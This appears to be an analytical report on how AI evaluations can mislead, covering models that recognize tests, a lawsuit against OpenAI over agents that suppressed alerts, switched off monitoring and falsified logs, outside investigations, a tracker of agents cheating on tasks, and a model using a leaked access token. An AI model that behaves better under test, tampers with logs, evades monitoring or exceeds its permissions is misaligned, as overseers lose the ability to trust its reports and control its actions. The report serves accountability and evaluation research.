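In the worst case, the model never fails a test it recognizes, so *a* is zero and *u* = *m* / (1 − *q*). With a *q* of 43%, a measured failure rate of 1% would mean a rate of about 1.75% in ordinary use. With a *q* of 90%, it would mean 10%. So even fairly common awareness can't hide a huge problem if the tests the model recognizes are otherwise like the rest. But the most dangerous scenarios may be the easiest to recognize, because users rarely ask such things, and that would make the test least informative about the behavior that matters most.

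A developer could estimate *u* more directly by checking a random sample of real conversations, with users' privacy protected. This works well for common failures such as bad medical advice, but badly for rare catastrophes, because it can detect them only after they happen.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Regulators have previously dealt with a product that detected when it was being tested. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Notice of Violation* (September 2015) accused Volkswagen of equipping nearly half a million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software used the steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and engine running time. It turned the emissions controls fully on for the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

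Repeating the official test would never have exposed this. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. Two Volkswagens that passed in the laboratory far exceeded the limit on the road. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which funded the work, had expected to show that American diesels were clean, so it was hard to accuse it of looking for a scandal. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for over a year before it confessed.

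The comparison with Volkswagen is limited because its engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators, whereas a model can learn to recognize tests without its developer intending it. Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't prove fraud. But a developer has a weaker defense if it knows its model recognizes tests and advertises the score without saying so.

The remedy is similar in both cases. The environmental agency announced within days that it would add tests under normal driving conditions. An AI regulator could send unannounced questions through the website that customers use. Its job would be harder, because a car's exhaust is easy to measure anywhere, while a tester has to invent a believable customer for an AI model.

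### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco over the breach. SB 53 didn't cover the breach, so he relied on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security. He also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices.

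Much of the evidence in California's complaint comes from OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint uses two of the company's later disclosures. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. About a month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

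Those two reports can't show what OpenAI knew in July, because they came afterward. They better support Bonta's request that a judge order changes now, since a public nuisance claim is partly about whether a danger continues. OpenAI's August account is more damaging on foreseeability, because in it OpenAI concedes that a team saw the messages and the unauthorized internet access in late May and that some early signals should have led to a faster response. OpenAI can answer that these signals look clearer in hindsight and that the leaders who restarted the tests didn't know about them.

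According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If both numbers use the same definition of an incident, OpenAI disclosed no more than a third of them. OpenAI might reply that the other incidents were trivial or that investigators used a broader definition. No court has ruled on this, and the allegation would be much easier to judge if OpenAI had published its definition along with its count.

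OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about the breach. Both points have some merit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and OpenAI's openness helped Bonta build his case. But if the allegation about the 80 incidents is right, OpenAI is in difficulty partly because it disclosed too little.

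The fines may not matter much. Bonta wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of the 53 or so undisclosed incidents as one violation, the total would be about $265,000. Counting each misled customer instead would make it far larger. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices, and court orders could force it to change how it runs its tests.

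### Whether outside evaluators solve the problem

Outside evaluators have no product to sell, so they lack the commercial interest that was associated with more favorable results in drug trials. After the breach, METR called for companies to log such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The METR inquiry shows that outside evaluators can still depend on the developer in other ways.

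Money is the smaller concern. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It needed the models to read the transcripts and couldn't have spent the $400,000 on anything else.

The terms of access matter more, because OpenAI could remove any information from METR's report that wasn't already public. METR had collected more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning for a private report, and OpenAI allowed it to publish 30 and paraphrase others. METR stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. That is sensible, and readers can at least hold METR to the statement.

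Wijk and colleagues also admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. The admission makes their factual account more believable, but readers should give less weight to their praise for OpenAI's cooperation.

Commenters on the forum LessWrong were harsher. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes. The criticism of the investigation's terms is fair, since OpenAI decided what METR could ask, but the report is still useful. METR published how many agents attacked, how they tampered with logs and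 where its own evidence fell short, all of which OpenAI would have had little reason to want published.

Some skeptics worry about ideology instead. Many evaluators come from a fairly small community that expects advanced AI to be very dangerous. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators, spent years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded much of the research on AI risk, including Redwood's. Someone with those views might look for alarming explanations. In this case, METR reported that when agents reasoned about falsifying their logs, the goal was always to fool the automated grader rather than people, which is the less alarming possibility. Commercial pressure and ideology could bias a report in opposite directions, but nobody can assume they cancel out. It would be better to have a second team with different views read the same transcripts.

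The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, has argued that access is not evidence. On METR's first two visits, for example, the researchers had desks at OpenAI, conversations with its staff and 285 real transcripts, but they still couldn't tell how complete their picture was. They needed a sample that OpenAI had not selected based on outcomes.

Cotra has also pointed out that outsiders have few standard claims to verify. An accountant can check a company's revenue against rules that every company follows, but no such rules define what an AI developer means by saying that its model poses "low" risk or can't yet replace a world-class weapons expert. An outsider can check whether the developer ran the tests it described but not whether its conclusion is correct, because nobody has agreed what result would make it wrong. Better access won't fix that, but regulators could start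 with narrower claims, such as "the grader missed fewer than 5% of unsafe answers on this set".

Outside evaluators can also design flawed tests. OpenAI describes a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, in which GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions outside the simulated network. In one, it used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. The institute hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were allowed to do on the internet, and it identified this as a possible cause. Some of the test's findings may therefore reflect vague instructions.

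An evaluator working for the European Commission wouldn't need an invitation, but it would still have to know which records to ask for.

### One test across many developers

Outside evaluators can give every company's model the same test, which developers seldom do convincingly. In December 2026 Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a measure of how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

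| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All five models faced the same scenarios, which makes the large differences between them hard to dismiss. If xAI had published its own cheating rate, its choice of scenarios might have explained a good or bad result. Google's two models are also far apart in the table, so a developer's name is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

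The small differences are much weaker evidence. If Gray Swan ran each scenario equally often, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, almost exactly Claude's rate. The gap between Claude and Astra could therefore come from one unusual scenario, however many times Gray Swan repeated it, while the gap between Claude and Grok would require at least a dozen such scenarios.

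After the July breach, it is encouraging that Astra, OpenAI's newer model, cheated least, and OpenAI says it has been training its models to stop when a task is broken. But 0.8% is an average over Gray Swan's scenarios, which may not resemble an impossible hacking task with hundreds of other agents offering to help. A model might also recognize the scenarios as tests. Developers have a reason to train for a well-known tracker, so Gray Swan will need to keep changing the scenarios and hold some back.

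### The election-information test

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reported that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT, so the overall figure doesn't describe any of these three very well. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7%.

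Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the interface for software developers. Voters generally use the website or app, where Anthropic can add instructions and tools, perhaps including links to official election information. If the objection is right, the test has the same problem of fit as Alder's evaluation. Outside evaluators have the same duty as developers to test what their claims are about.

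The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web version. That is the right kind of answer, and if the figures support it, Anthropic's objection is much weaker. But it still matters how close the results were. Suppose the testers had asked 60 questions on the website and Claude got 15 wrong. That 25% error rate might seem comparable to one in three, and with so few questions the difference could easily be chance, but it could also mean that the safeguards had prevented a quarter of the errors.

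Microsoft took a different approach and said it had improved Copilot's election answers. They may have improved, but that doesn't contradict the October result, and only a new test could show by how much. For Claude, the testers could put the same questions through both interfaces on the same day and have graders mark the answers without knowing which interface produced them. Anthropic could help by stating which safeguards were active in each. Better performance through another interface would not help a voter who got the wrong deadline from the website.
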